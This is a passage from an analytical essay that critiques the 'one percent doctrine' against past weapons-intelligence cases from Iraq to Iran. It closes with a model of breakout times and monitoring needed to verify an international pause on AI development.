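One reply to the symmetry objection is that the two catastrophes may have very different probabilities. An inspection could in principle provoke a catastrophic war, but if the chance of that is one in a million and the chance that the laboratory exists is one in a hundred, nobody should treat the dangers as equal. The symmetry objection therefore doesn't justify doing nothing. But this reply doesn't support the doctrine either, because it requires comparing the two probabilities, and an official who treats one of them as certain cannot do that.

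Stern and Wiener weigh the reduction in the target risk, plus any side benefits, against the cost of acting and the new risks it creates. In their example, an attack that would kill 500,000 people has a one percent chance of happening each year, which gives an expected 5,000 deaths a year. They would add a "catastrophe premium" because people mind a single mass disaster more, perhaps ten times more, than the same number of separate deaths.

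A premium of that size would not change the decision about the laboratory. If the laboratory exists, bombing immediately saves 15,000 more people than inspecting, or an expected 150 at a one percent probability. If it doesn't exist, bombing kills 29,900 more people than inspecting, or an expected 29,601. For bombing to be the better choice, a death from the germ would have to count almost 200 times as much as a death from the war. The war would also deserve a catastrophe premium, because it would kill 30,000 people.

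Acting may also create the very risk that the government wants to remove. Stern and Wiener quote Brookings analysts who warned that a state facing attack may use its weapons before it loses them, or give them to a group that will. This danger is greatest when the suspicion is true. The table's figure of 5,000 deaths for bombing a real laboratory may therefore be too low, and Cheney's rule relies entirely on that figure.

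A defender could try to repair the rule by exempting catastrophes that have only a small chance of happening. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* explains that without some exemption, even a tiny increase in catastrophic risk could outweigh any benefit. But the article also offers a proof that two kinds of exemption each violate a condition that a good rule for choosing between risky policies should meet. The proof depends on technical assumptions and does not cover every interpretation of the principle. A cutoff at one percent is awkward because ten independent suspicions, each with a 0.9 percent chance of being true, would all fall below it, while a single suspicion at exactly one percent would receive the full response. The chance that at least one of the ten is true is almost 9 percent.

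Another reply is that deaths in an epidemic are irreversible, whereas a government can apologise for a mistaken inspection. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, objects that the word is poorly defined, since time moves in one direction and every loss is in some sense irreversible. He separates two more useful meanings, one concerning option value, the benefit of keeping choices open while more information arrives, and the other concerning losses so distinctive, or even unique, that nothing can replace them. Manson (2007) distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asked whether each is purely descriptive or also implies that the change is bad. A defender of precaution usually needs a sense that implies the change is bad, because plenty of irreversible changes are harmless or welcome.

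In the laboratory case, the dead are irreplaceable whether a germ or a bomb kills them, so this consideration favours neither bombing nor inspecting. Option value favours inspecting first, because the government could still bomb later, whereas bombing first would rule out an inspection. If the laboratory is real, though, bombing later would have worse consequences than bombing now.

That changes if waiting also removes options. Once the neighbour has moved the germ out of the laboratory, bombing the building achieves nothing. Kenneth Pollack, who advocated invading Iraq, made this kind of argument when he said that war now would do considerable harm but war later might do unimaginable harm. Stern and Wiener accept that acting early can be better when a threat is growing, but note that the argument would also permit attacks on countries with no present ability to strike, based on guesses about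 their plans. A deadline is a good reason to inspect sooner, but a reason to bomb only if the evidence is strong enough to justify the irreversible harm that bombing would do.

The most serious defence of precaution concerns cases in which nobody knows the probabilities. The Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* criticises precaution for exchanging "an uncertain risk for a sure one" and recommends cost-benefit analysis instead, but admits that such analysis requires unavailable information about the likelihood and size of the harm. Read and Burnham's *Risky Business* defends precaution in these cases when the possible harm is ruinous. Haller's *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk* accepts the parallel with Pascal's wager and argues that prudence alone can justify precaution, even for people who doubt the models that predict a catastrophe. His argument is strongest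 when a credible model predicts disaster from carrying on and no comparable model predicts disaster from stopping. If equally credible models predict disaster from each course, the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager applies to his argument too.

Giving more weight to the worst outcomes is reasonable when probabilities are unknown. But someone who says the chance is one percent cannot use this defence, because they are claiming to know the probability roughly. If the figure really is unknown, the chance that a strike will start a war may be unknown as well, and the government should then consider the worst outcome of every action. In the laboratory case, that leads to maximin and so to an inspection.

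Officials also rarely know nothing about how likely a threat is. In the invented case, inspecting is the best choice whether the probability is one percent or twenty, so the official does not need to know which figure is right.

### The version that survives

The doctrine is defensible if it means that a very small chance of catastrophe can justify a precaution, as long as the precaution's risks are smaller than the risks it removes. This is close to the Rio wording of the precautionary principle and to Tenet's version of Cheney's remark. Cheney's claim about certainty is indefensible once we count the victims of a mistaken response.

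Stern and Wiener recommend being "precautionary about the Precautionary Principle", by which they mean examining the dangers of a precaution before adopting it. They wanted the White House to review counterterrorism measures in this way, as it already reviewed environmental regulations. Because a threat may not leave time for a review, they suggest that officials analyse hypothetical cases in advance and update the results when a real one arises. They would require more analysis where a mistake would do more harm, and less where the decision is urgent. This does not settle the hardest cases, in which a mistake would be disastrous but there is almost no time for analysis.

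## Suspected weapons programmes: false alarms, real finds and misses

The truth about a suspected weapons programme may come out only years after leaders have acted on the suspicion, or never. Critics of the one percent doctrine usually cite Iraq, which the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 over weapons that did not exist. How far that war counts against the doctrine depends on how likely leaders thought it was that Iraq had the weapons, because being wrongly 95 percent sure is a different mistake from acting on a one percent chance.

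### Iraq before 1991

American intelligence had made the opposite mistake about Iraq a decade earlier. In November 1990, shortly before the first Gulf War, analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the war, defectors and other sources revealed a large one. In 2005 the WMD Commission, which President Bush had appointed, published a report whose Iraq chapter, *Case Study*, quotes the agencies' later view that Iraq "had been much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected."

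The agencies' prewar estimate of Iraq's biological weapons was worse. They thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In 1995, after UN inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with evidence of suspicious imports and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted to having made 30 times as much. It had also filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents and deployed some of them.

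| Programme | US estimate before the 1991 war | What emerged afterwards | US estimate, October 2002 | What investigators found after the 2003 invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No bomb likely until the late 1990s | A broad programme, much closer to a bomb | Rebuilding under way, bomb likely by 2007 to 2009 | No attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
| Biological | Up to 1,000 litres of agent | 30,165 litres | Active, and mostly larger than before 1991 | No stockpiles and no mobile factories |

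The underestimates of 1990 helped to cause the overestimates of 2002, because analysts whom Iraq had fooled once were determined not to be fooled again. By 1997 they believed that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough fissile material for a bomb. They had no firm evidence that it had started, but six years had passed since the war and they could not tell whether it already had. After UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, the intelligence agencies had even less information.

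### How the suspicion hardened

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies set out their joint view in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment. They expressed their confidence in words, without percentages. The Senate Intelligence Committee later listed the confidence levels in two sections of its report, *D. Explaining Uncertainties* and *J. Explaining Uncertainties*. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed forbidden chemical and biological weapons and was continuing all its weapons programmes. They had only moderate confidence that it was likely to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009.

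In a dissent printed with the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments* (2002), the State Department's intelligence bureau accepted that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was probably making at least a limited effort to get them. But it did not think the evidence made a compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive programme.

Much of the nuclear case against Iraq concerned high-strength aluminium tubes that it was trying to buy. Most US intelligence agencies thought they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy considered them poorly suited to that, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought artillery rockets far more likely. The tubes were made of the same material and had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts who thought the tubes were for centrifuges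 dismissed Iraq's rocket explanation as a cover story. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

The case that Iraq had biological weapons depended mainly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile factories. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and would not let the Americans do so. The Defense Department's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to check whether he was truthful, because it considered itself only a conduit. In December 2000 the American intelligence agencies still cautioned that they could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2002, mainly because of Curveball, they had gone from believing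 that Iraq could have biological weapons to stating with high confidence that it had them.

Curveball was a fabricator. Three other sources seemed to support him, but one later recanted, and the CIA had judged another, an exile, to be a fabricator months before the estimate. The exile's claims went into the estimate anyway because the Defense Department had issued a warning about him but had never recalled his report. When Colin Powell, the secretary of state, was trying to remove doubtful material from his February 2003 speech to the UN, nobody told him about the problems with Curveball or the exile. The CIA did not formally withdraw Curveball's reporting until May 2004.

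On chemical weapons, the agencies admitted having little specific information about the stockpile, yet estimated it at between 100 and 500 metric tons.

The WMD Commission criticised the analysts for treating a reasonable hypothesis as a presumption and requiring evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. It did not criticise them for suspecting Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and concealed weapons programmes before. Some analysts took contradictory information as a sign that Iraq was hiding things well. But evidence should raise the probability of a hidden programme only if it is more likely to appear when the programme exists than when it doesn't. Iraq would have denied having weapons whether or not it had them, so the denials should have changed the estimate very little.

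British officials made much the same error. The Iraq Inquiry's *Executive Summary*, published in 2016, describes an "ingrained belief" and too much reliance on Iraq's past behaviour. The inquiry found that neither the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, nor the policymakers ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had any such weapons or programmes. UN inspectors had returned and carried out about 700 inspections at 500 sites without finding any weapons of mass destruction, according to The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain’s intelligence community for its role in the Iraq War*. The inquiry considers that the committee should have formally reassessed its judgements after the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported to the Security Council on February 14, 2003. On March 17 the committee's chairman was still telling Tony Blair, the prime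 minister, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

An earlier British review, by Lord Butler, found in July 2004 that the government's public dossier on Iraq went to the outer limits of the available intelligence and left out important warnings about how thin it was. Two months later, according to the Iraq Inquiry, the Secret Intelligence Service withdrew a significant part of the intelligence behind the committee's assessments, which left the case weaker than the one Butler had reviewed.

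The suspicion had some basis. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the report that Charles Duelfer, head of the Iraq Survey Group, presented to Congress in 2004, concluded that Iraq's capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991" but that Saddam wanted to recreate it once sanctions ended, chiefly because of Iran. He had no written plan, and no group of officials was working on one. His lieutenants knew what he wanted from long association with him and from occasional remarks. The evidence for this intention is weaker than the evidence about the stockpiles, since much of it comes from prisoners who were worried about prosecution.

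### What the error cost

*Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (Chilcot, 2016) gives the British inquiry's estimate that the invasion and the instability after it had killed at least 150,000 Iraqis by July 2009, "and probably many more", most of them civilians. The conflict also drove more than a million people from their homes and killed more than 200 British citizens. Almost 4,500 American personnel died, according to MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016). The Congressional Research Service counted about $815 billion in American war funding up to 2014, excluding decades of future care for wounded veterans.

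The loss of credibility is harder to measure, but it affected decisions. In August 2013 the House of Commons voted against joining a military response to a chemical attack in Syria. The prime minister, David Cameron, told the House that the Iraq episode had "well and truly poisoned" the well of public opinion. UN investigators later confirmed that the attackers had used sarin. Members had other concerns, including the fear of another long war, so Iraq cannot explain every vote. Still, the mistaken belief ten years earlier that Iraq had a stockpile made people more sceptical about the chemical attack in Syria. The Iraq Inquiry observed in 2016 that the war was still shaping debates about when to intervene.

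Against these costs, the invasion removed a brutal ruler who might have rebuilt his weapons. The Iraq Survey Group judged that sanctions on Iraq were close to ending in practice by the end of 1999, so the restraint on him was weakening. Blair made this argument after the war, when he told the Commons that Saddam had "retained the intent and the capability". Chilcot replied that Blair had not given this reason before the war, and concluded that containment could have been adapted and continued for some time. Blair accepted responsibility for the decision "without exception or excuse" in the Tony Blair Institute's *Statement in Response to The Report of the Chilcot Iraq Inquiry* (2016).

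### A small probability or a mistaken near-certainty?

In August 2002, before the intelligence agencies had written their estimate, Cheney told a veterans' convention that there was "no doubt" Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. Blair told the Commons on March 18, 2003 that it was "palpably absurd" to claim that Saddam had destroyed his weapons. Both men, like most of their analysts, put the probability close to 100 percent, and Cheney did not argue in public that a one percent chance was enough to invade Iraq.

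The threshold formula shows how much the estimated probability matters. Suppose a mistaken invasion kills about 155,000 people, roughly Chilcot's minimum for Iraqis plus the American and British dead. If the probability of a real threat is one percent, invading is justified only if acting on a real threat would save about 15 million lives on balance. If the probability is 90 percent, saving about 17,000 on balance is enough. A government that believed in a one percent chance and had foreseen the deaths would therefore have struggled to justify the war, while governments that thought themselves almost certain found it much easier.

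But the case for war also required that Saddam would use the weapons against the West or give them to terrorists, and the leaders had much less reason to be sure of this. The American agencies had low confidence in their ability to judge whether he would share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qaeda. They thought he was stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States for the moment, but might turn to al-Qaeda if he became desperate, and an invasion was likely to make him desperate. Blair had been warned that an invasion might itself allow terrorists to get Iraq's weapons.

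If analysts had been right to be 90 percent sure that Saddam had the weapons, and there was a 2 percent chance that he would pass them on under containment, the chance of the feared transfer would have been 1.8 percent. Leaders treated that possibility much as Cheney had proposed. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice conceded that there would always be some uncertainty about how soon Saddam could have a nuclear weapon, but added that "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud."

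Iraq is weaker evidence against low action thresholds than critics suppose, because it is hard to imagine Congress or the Commons voting for war without the false near-certainty about the weapons. Iraq is much better evidence against the part of Cheney's remark that dismissed analysis, since inspectors were already in the country and letting them continue would have cost very little compared with an invasion.

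The analysts may also have become overconfident because they could infer from the doctrine what their leaders wanted to hear. The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure on their assessments, and the analysts all denied it, but the commission had no mandate to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the classified estimate with the version the CIA published a week before Congress voted, and found "striking differences". It accused the intelligence community of misrepresenting its own findings.

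### Cheaper errors and a correct suspicion

On August 20, 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory near Khartoum, Sudan. A CIA agent had collected soil near the plant, and a laboratory had found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Officials also believed bin Laden had a financial interest in the factory. President Clinton and his advisers were confident enough to attack without an inspection. One man died at the site, and Sudan lost an important source of medicines. The United States froze the owner's assets, then released them when he sued.

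The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment, although Clinton and Tenet still defended it. The strike is usually counted as a false alarm, and it probably was one, but the missiles destroyed the building that inspectors would have wanted to test. The commission also thought that criticism of the al-Shifa strike, along with other setbacks, had probably affected later decisions about using force against bin Laden. If it is right, a doubtful strike helped make the government slower to act on a much better-founded threat. Clinton's national security adviser said that he had felt no such constraint.

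In 1998 American intelligence analysts noticed large-scale tunnelling at Kumchang-ri, in North Korea. They suspected that it was for an underground reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium, which would have broken a 1994 agreement. North Korea at first demanded $300 million for a visit. After months of talks, it admitted an American team in May 1999, which found a large, unfinished and mostly empty set of tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site held no reactor or plutonium plant and was not well suited to either. The United States had meanwhile promised North Korea hundreds of thousands of tons of food aid, but denied that this was payment for the visit.

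Even if North Korea allowed the visit in exchange for food, that was much better than bombing an empty tunnel in a country with artillery in range of Seoul. But the visit settled the question only for one site, and inspectors can clear one site more easily than a whole country. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret, and in 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a working centrifuge plant at Yongbyon.

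Syria did have a secret reactor, in the desert at al-Kibar. In 2007 Israel gave the Americans photographs taken inside the building, which showed what looked like a North Korean type of reactor. American analysts had high confidence that it was a reactor, but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium or any work on a bomb. Israel asked Bush to destroy it and he declined. He wrote in his memoirs that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies would say that it had a weapons programme. After Iraq, he had good reason to take that standard seriously.

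Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on September 6, 2007. Syria did not retaliate, and Israel made that easier by not admitting the attack until 2018. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. *Seeking the Bomb*, a study of how states pursue nuclear weapons, treats the project as a real weapons effort that the attack thwarted. Israel's lower threshold turned out well in this case, but Israel also had much better evidence than Cheney's rule requires, including photographs from inside the building.

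### The Soviet biological programme

The largest known miss was the germ weapons programme of the Soviet Union, a country that nobody could have bombed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded the programme, much of it inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The American government suspected an accident at a weapons site, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible.

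Western governments suspected a violation but had little idea of its size until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. He described work on a strain of plague that antibiotics could not cure. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

No Soviet germ weapon was ever used on a Western city, so the West lost no lives through this miss, though that was partly luck. It is unclear what a lower standard of evidence would have achieved, since attacking the Soviet Union would have risked nuclear war even with perfect evidence. Less drastic responses, such as demanding access to Sverdlovsk, buying more vaccine and recruiting scientists, were worthwhile even if the probability of a threat was quite low. Western governments erred in assuming that what they could not see was probably small.

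### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Few disputed before June 2025 that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent needed for a bomb, and IAEA inspectors visited its facilities almost every day. The dispute was about whether Iran was trying to make a weapon. American intelligence agencies and the IAEA held that it had halted its organised weapons programme in 2003, according to Mint's *US intelligence finds Iran’s nuclear weapon development timeline unchanged*.

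In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the agencies still believed Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. In June President Trump said that he did not care what she had said and that Iran was very close to having one. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said Iran could have one within a year or even a few months. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*, in The Straits Times, reports a similar estimate from the agencies of three to six months if Iran decided to build a weapon, but the ability to build one quickly is not evidence that a country has started.

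On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day. Israel attacked Iran on June 13, and on June 22 American bombers struck the nuclear complexes at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. No inspector has seen the new plant, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where it is or what condition it is in, according to Reuters reporting cited in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026).

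The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating, and Trump claimed that they had "obliterated" the country's programme. But American analysts estimated that Iran would now need nine months to a year to build a weapon, only about six months longer than before. The IAEA believed that about half of the uranium enriched to 60 percent had been in tunnels at Isfahan, but it could no longer check.

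On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. Vice-President Vance said the goal was to prevent an Iranian nuclear weapon. After two months, the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build one had not changed, partly because American attacks had concentrated on conventional forces and partly because few nuclear targets remained that bombs could easily and safely destroy. Iran still had its uranium. Meanwhile, it severely restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, blocking about a fifth of the world's oil supplies and setting off an energy crisis.

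The two sides agreed a truce on April 7, but it did not last. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that in July, intelligence analysts judged that the continuing American strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites experts who thought Iran might still hold enough uranium for up to ten bombs, if it enriched the material further. By late August the war was running down American military stocks, according to Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026).

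In November 2026 the IAEA still could not account for 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or for more than eight tonnes of less enriched material. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of this material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Nobody outside Iran knows whether it has. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but had no access to other facilities, and that the agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council. Grossi had also said that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the bombed sites. Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition reported that an Iranian deputy foreign minister had ruled out inspections of those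 sites until the war was permanently over.

It is too early to call Iran a success or a false alarm. Iran had a real capability, but no one established that it had decided to build a weapon. The attacks gained some time but ended the inspections that would have shown whether Iran was using that capability to build one. Cheney's rule works especially badly here. Nobody can now verify where the uranium is, so a secret Iranian bomb project is harder to rule out than it was in early June 2025. An official who treats whatever cannot be ruled out as certain would take that as a reason to attack again.

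### Do attacks delay programmes or harden them?

The best-known attack on a nuclear site is Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Cheney admired the attack, and as defense secretary in 1991 he thanked the Israelis for making the American task in the Gulf War easier. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, later claimed that neither Iraq nor Syria ever fully resumed its nuclear programme after Israel bombed it.

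The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls Yadlin's claim deeply misleading at best. It cites three scholars who found that the Osirak raid convinced Iraq's leaders they needed their own deterrent. An article summarised by the Belfer Center likewise concludes that the attack set off "a far more focused and determined Iraqi effort", which had brought Iraq to the threshold of a bomb by 1991. American analysts failed to see this programme, which was secret, whereas Osirak had been a visible, French-built reactor under international inspection.

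Leaving Osirak alone might also have been dangerous, because Iraq could have found a way to take plutonium from the reactor. The Syrian case suggests that strikes sometimes work. Syria depended on North Korea for its reactor, had no large programme of its own to fall back on, and was in a civil war four years later, whereas Iraq had money, scientists and ten years to continue its work. The article on Osirak also argues that attacking a single research reactor may have very different effects from attacking a country that is mastering the whole process of making nuclear fuel. Iran is such a country, and its scientists already know how to build centrifuges.

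Larger comparisons include too few cases to settle the matter. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts just over a dozen occasions since 1941 when nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons were targeted. Several were wartime raids, and the war itself also affected those programmes.

The attacked programmes are not a random sample. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every instance they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear sites or seriously considered doing so. They found that states were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. If such countries are also unusually determined to get a bomb, many of them would have kept trying whether or not anyone bombed them. Anyone simply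 comparing attacked and unattacked programmes would then mistake this existing determination for an effect of the attacks.

### Why these cases do not give an error rate

Researchers have tried to count how often suspicions of this kind turn out to be true. According to Koch, in *Weapons grade*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery reviewed American intelligence analyses and found a decades-long pattern of overestimating nuclear threats. He thinks the pattern is dangerous because it can lead to rash decisions. *Misunderestimation*, a 2006 conference paper, describes the American record as uneven because analysts overestimated some countries' progress and underestimated others'. Montgomery and Adam Mount published an article on the same question in 2014 under almost the same title. On the political science website Good Authority, a scholar who compared American, British and German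 archives also describes both overblown panics and surprise discoveries.

A plausible reason overestimates are more common is that agencies can often see what a country is able to build, from its reactors, factories and purchases, but seldom whether its leaders have decided to build it. Analysts who judge by ability will predict many bombs that are never built. Underestimates also have a long history. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* recounts that at the end of the Second World War, American agencies thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet atomic bomb, and the head of the Manhattan Project predicted that it would take twenty years. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

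American predictions of proliferation have also become more accurate over time, and the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* tests several explanations for the improvement. It sensibly scores only testable assessments, but this means vague warnings are never marked wrong. A single error rate for the whole period since 1945 would mix early guesses with later, better work, and would still leave out some of the warnings that leaders hear most often.

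Misses are especially hard to count. Iraq's pre-1991 programme became known because Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors, and the Soviet one because a scientist defected. If a government successfully hid a small programme and later abandoned it, the programme may not appear in anyone's records. False alarms also go uncounted, because when an agency quietly checks a suspicion and drops it, nobody holds an inquiry or writes a book about it. The famous false alarms are therefore mostly the ones that led to missile strikes or an invasion.

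A warning can also look wrong because it led to action that removed the threat. American agencies suspected Taiwan of working towards a nuclear weapon, and in 1988 Washington forced it to shut the programme down. Anyone who judged a forecast of a Taiwanese bomb by whether Taiwan built one would call it an overestimate, although the programme was real and the warning helped to end it. The same may be true of Syria, where nobody will ever know whether the reactor would have led to a weapon.

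The cases are also not independent. The underestimate of Iraq's weapons programmes in 1990 contributed to the overestimate in 2002, which influenced Bush's caution about Syria in 2007. Counting these as three separate trials would overstate the evidence. An agency's track record would give a usable base rate only if it included the suspicions that nobody acted on.

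## How long a covert AI project would need

Outsiders could estimate how quickly Iran might build a bomb because inspectors had weighed its uranium. A hidden AI project has no comparable stockpile to measure, and published estimates of its breakout time range from 4.4 months to more than ten years. Much of that spread comes from different assumptions about what the project must achieve, and little from disagreement about how many chips a cheater could keep.

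### Uranium and chips

Nuclear breakout time usually means the time a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In months, it is roughly the enrichment work remaining divided by the work the country's centrifuges can do in a month. Inspectors can weigh the uranium, test its enrichment and count the centrifuges, and the amount needed for a bomb doesn't change from year to year. The method leaves out the work of turning uranium into a weapon, which is harder to judge, and it stops working when inspectors lose track of the stock, as they did in Iran.

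Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through their supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies can make the chips. Quantities of chips are usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

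But better algorithms let the same chips train a stronger system, so a stock of chips that is harmless when governments sign a treaty may be dangerous ten years later. Scher and Thiergart count algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. The amount of computing needed is also unknown because, unlike nuclear weapons, superintelligence (AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) has never been built.

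### Chips, ideas and people

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. One of its authors guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under it, but adds, "Nobody knows". The author expects the number to fall over time as chips wear out and inspectors keep looking for them, but knows of no good estimate of how long chips last.

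This fifty-fold range may matter less than it seems. The economist Li Gan assumes in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that research speed rises with the square root of the computing power used. On that assumption, fifty times as many chips would make research only about seven times as fast.

A secret project also needs algorithms, which chip controls do less to restrict. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute author cites early research that found about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations took less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Even thorough chip controls would therefore prevent only about a third of such work. Many ideas still need to be tested in a large training run, though, which would be difficult for a project with few chips.

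Trained staff may be scarcer than chips. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom probably hundreds are critical to progress. One author's gut estimate is that frontier algorithms would improve at about a third of their current rate without the top 500. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of 500 people.

That advantage disappears once AI systems can do the research themselves, so a project's breakout time depends heavily on the AI it starts with. Gan models a "takeoff" from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at the end as at the start. At full speed, the first half of the takeoff takes about 15 months and the second half about three, so a project that appeared to be halfway there would already have used five-sixths of the time.

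### Gan's twelve months

In Gan's main example, two countries have agreed to pause. The leader complies, but the follower, which is six months behind, secretly continues. The follower progresses through its own research and through what Gan calls diffusion, which means absorbing what the leader has already worked out. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and initially accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress.

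As the gap narrows there is less left to copy, and the follower has to rely on its own slow research. This is why it takes 12 months to make up a six-month lag. In the simplest version, where the follower's own research adds a constant amount a each month, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap, and the gap starts at G, the catch-up time is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Gan's full version also assumes that computing power doubles every six months even while both countries comply, so research can go twice as fast with each passing year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause catches up in 8.61 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.74, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed. A rule that inspectors must find any violation within ten months would be good enough at first but too slow a year later. If the follower had as much computing power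 as the leader and copied nothing, it would need only 4.4 months even at the start of the pause.

The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Arms controllers have dealt with this problem before. A 1989 American paper on the START nuclear treaty, cited by Gan, distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered and having countermeasures ready in time.

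To find out how short the window can get before an agreement fails, Gan gives each outcome a score. Each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from a successful secret breakout. If one side cheats, monitoring uncovers it at random, at an average rate of m findings a month, so the chance of escaping notice for a whole window of w months is e^(−mw). A country that is caught ends up in the race. Cheating therefore does not pay if

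3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This requires mw to be at least 0.383. But monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m cannot exceed about 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window w of 6.89 months. With no delay in restarting, the follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, each country would lose more from the monitoring needed to deter cheating than it would gain from the agreement.

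Deterrence in this sense is weak protection. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats has a 68 percent chance of escaping detection until it is too late. A country complies only because the loss it would suffer if caught is large enough to cancel the expected gain from cheating. Cutting the chance of escape to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. Gan also assumes that every finding is true, which no real inspectorate could guarantee.

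All these inputs are illustrative. Gan writes that the numbers "describe a scenario" and are not estimates, and that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to strategic control. Small changes move the date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never possible |
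| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has the leader's computing power and copies nothing | never possible |

The game also assumes much lower risks of catastrophe than the accompanying model of AI development. When Gan uses the model's risks, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At first, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, and the follower would know this.

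Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The claim that the follower's catch-up time would fall is much better supported, since Gan proves that it must keep falling if capabilities stay frozen and the follower's research capacity keeps growing.

### Plan A's decade

On July 9, 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario of what its authors think governments should do. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, declare their chips, and open their data centres to inspectors. They let AI advance until it matches top human experts in 2035, then pause for five years.

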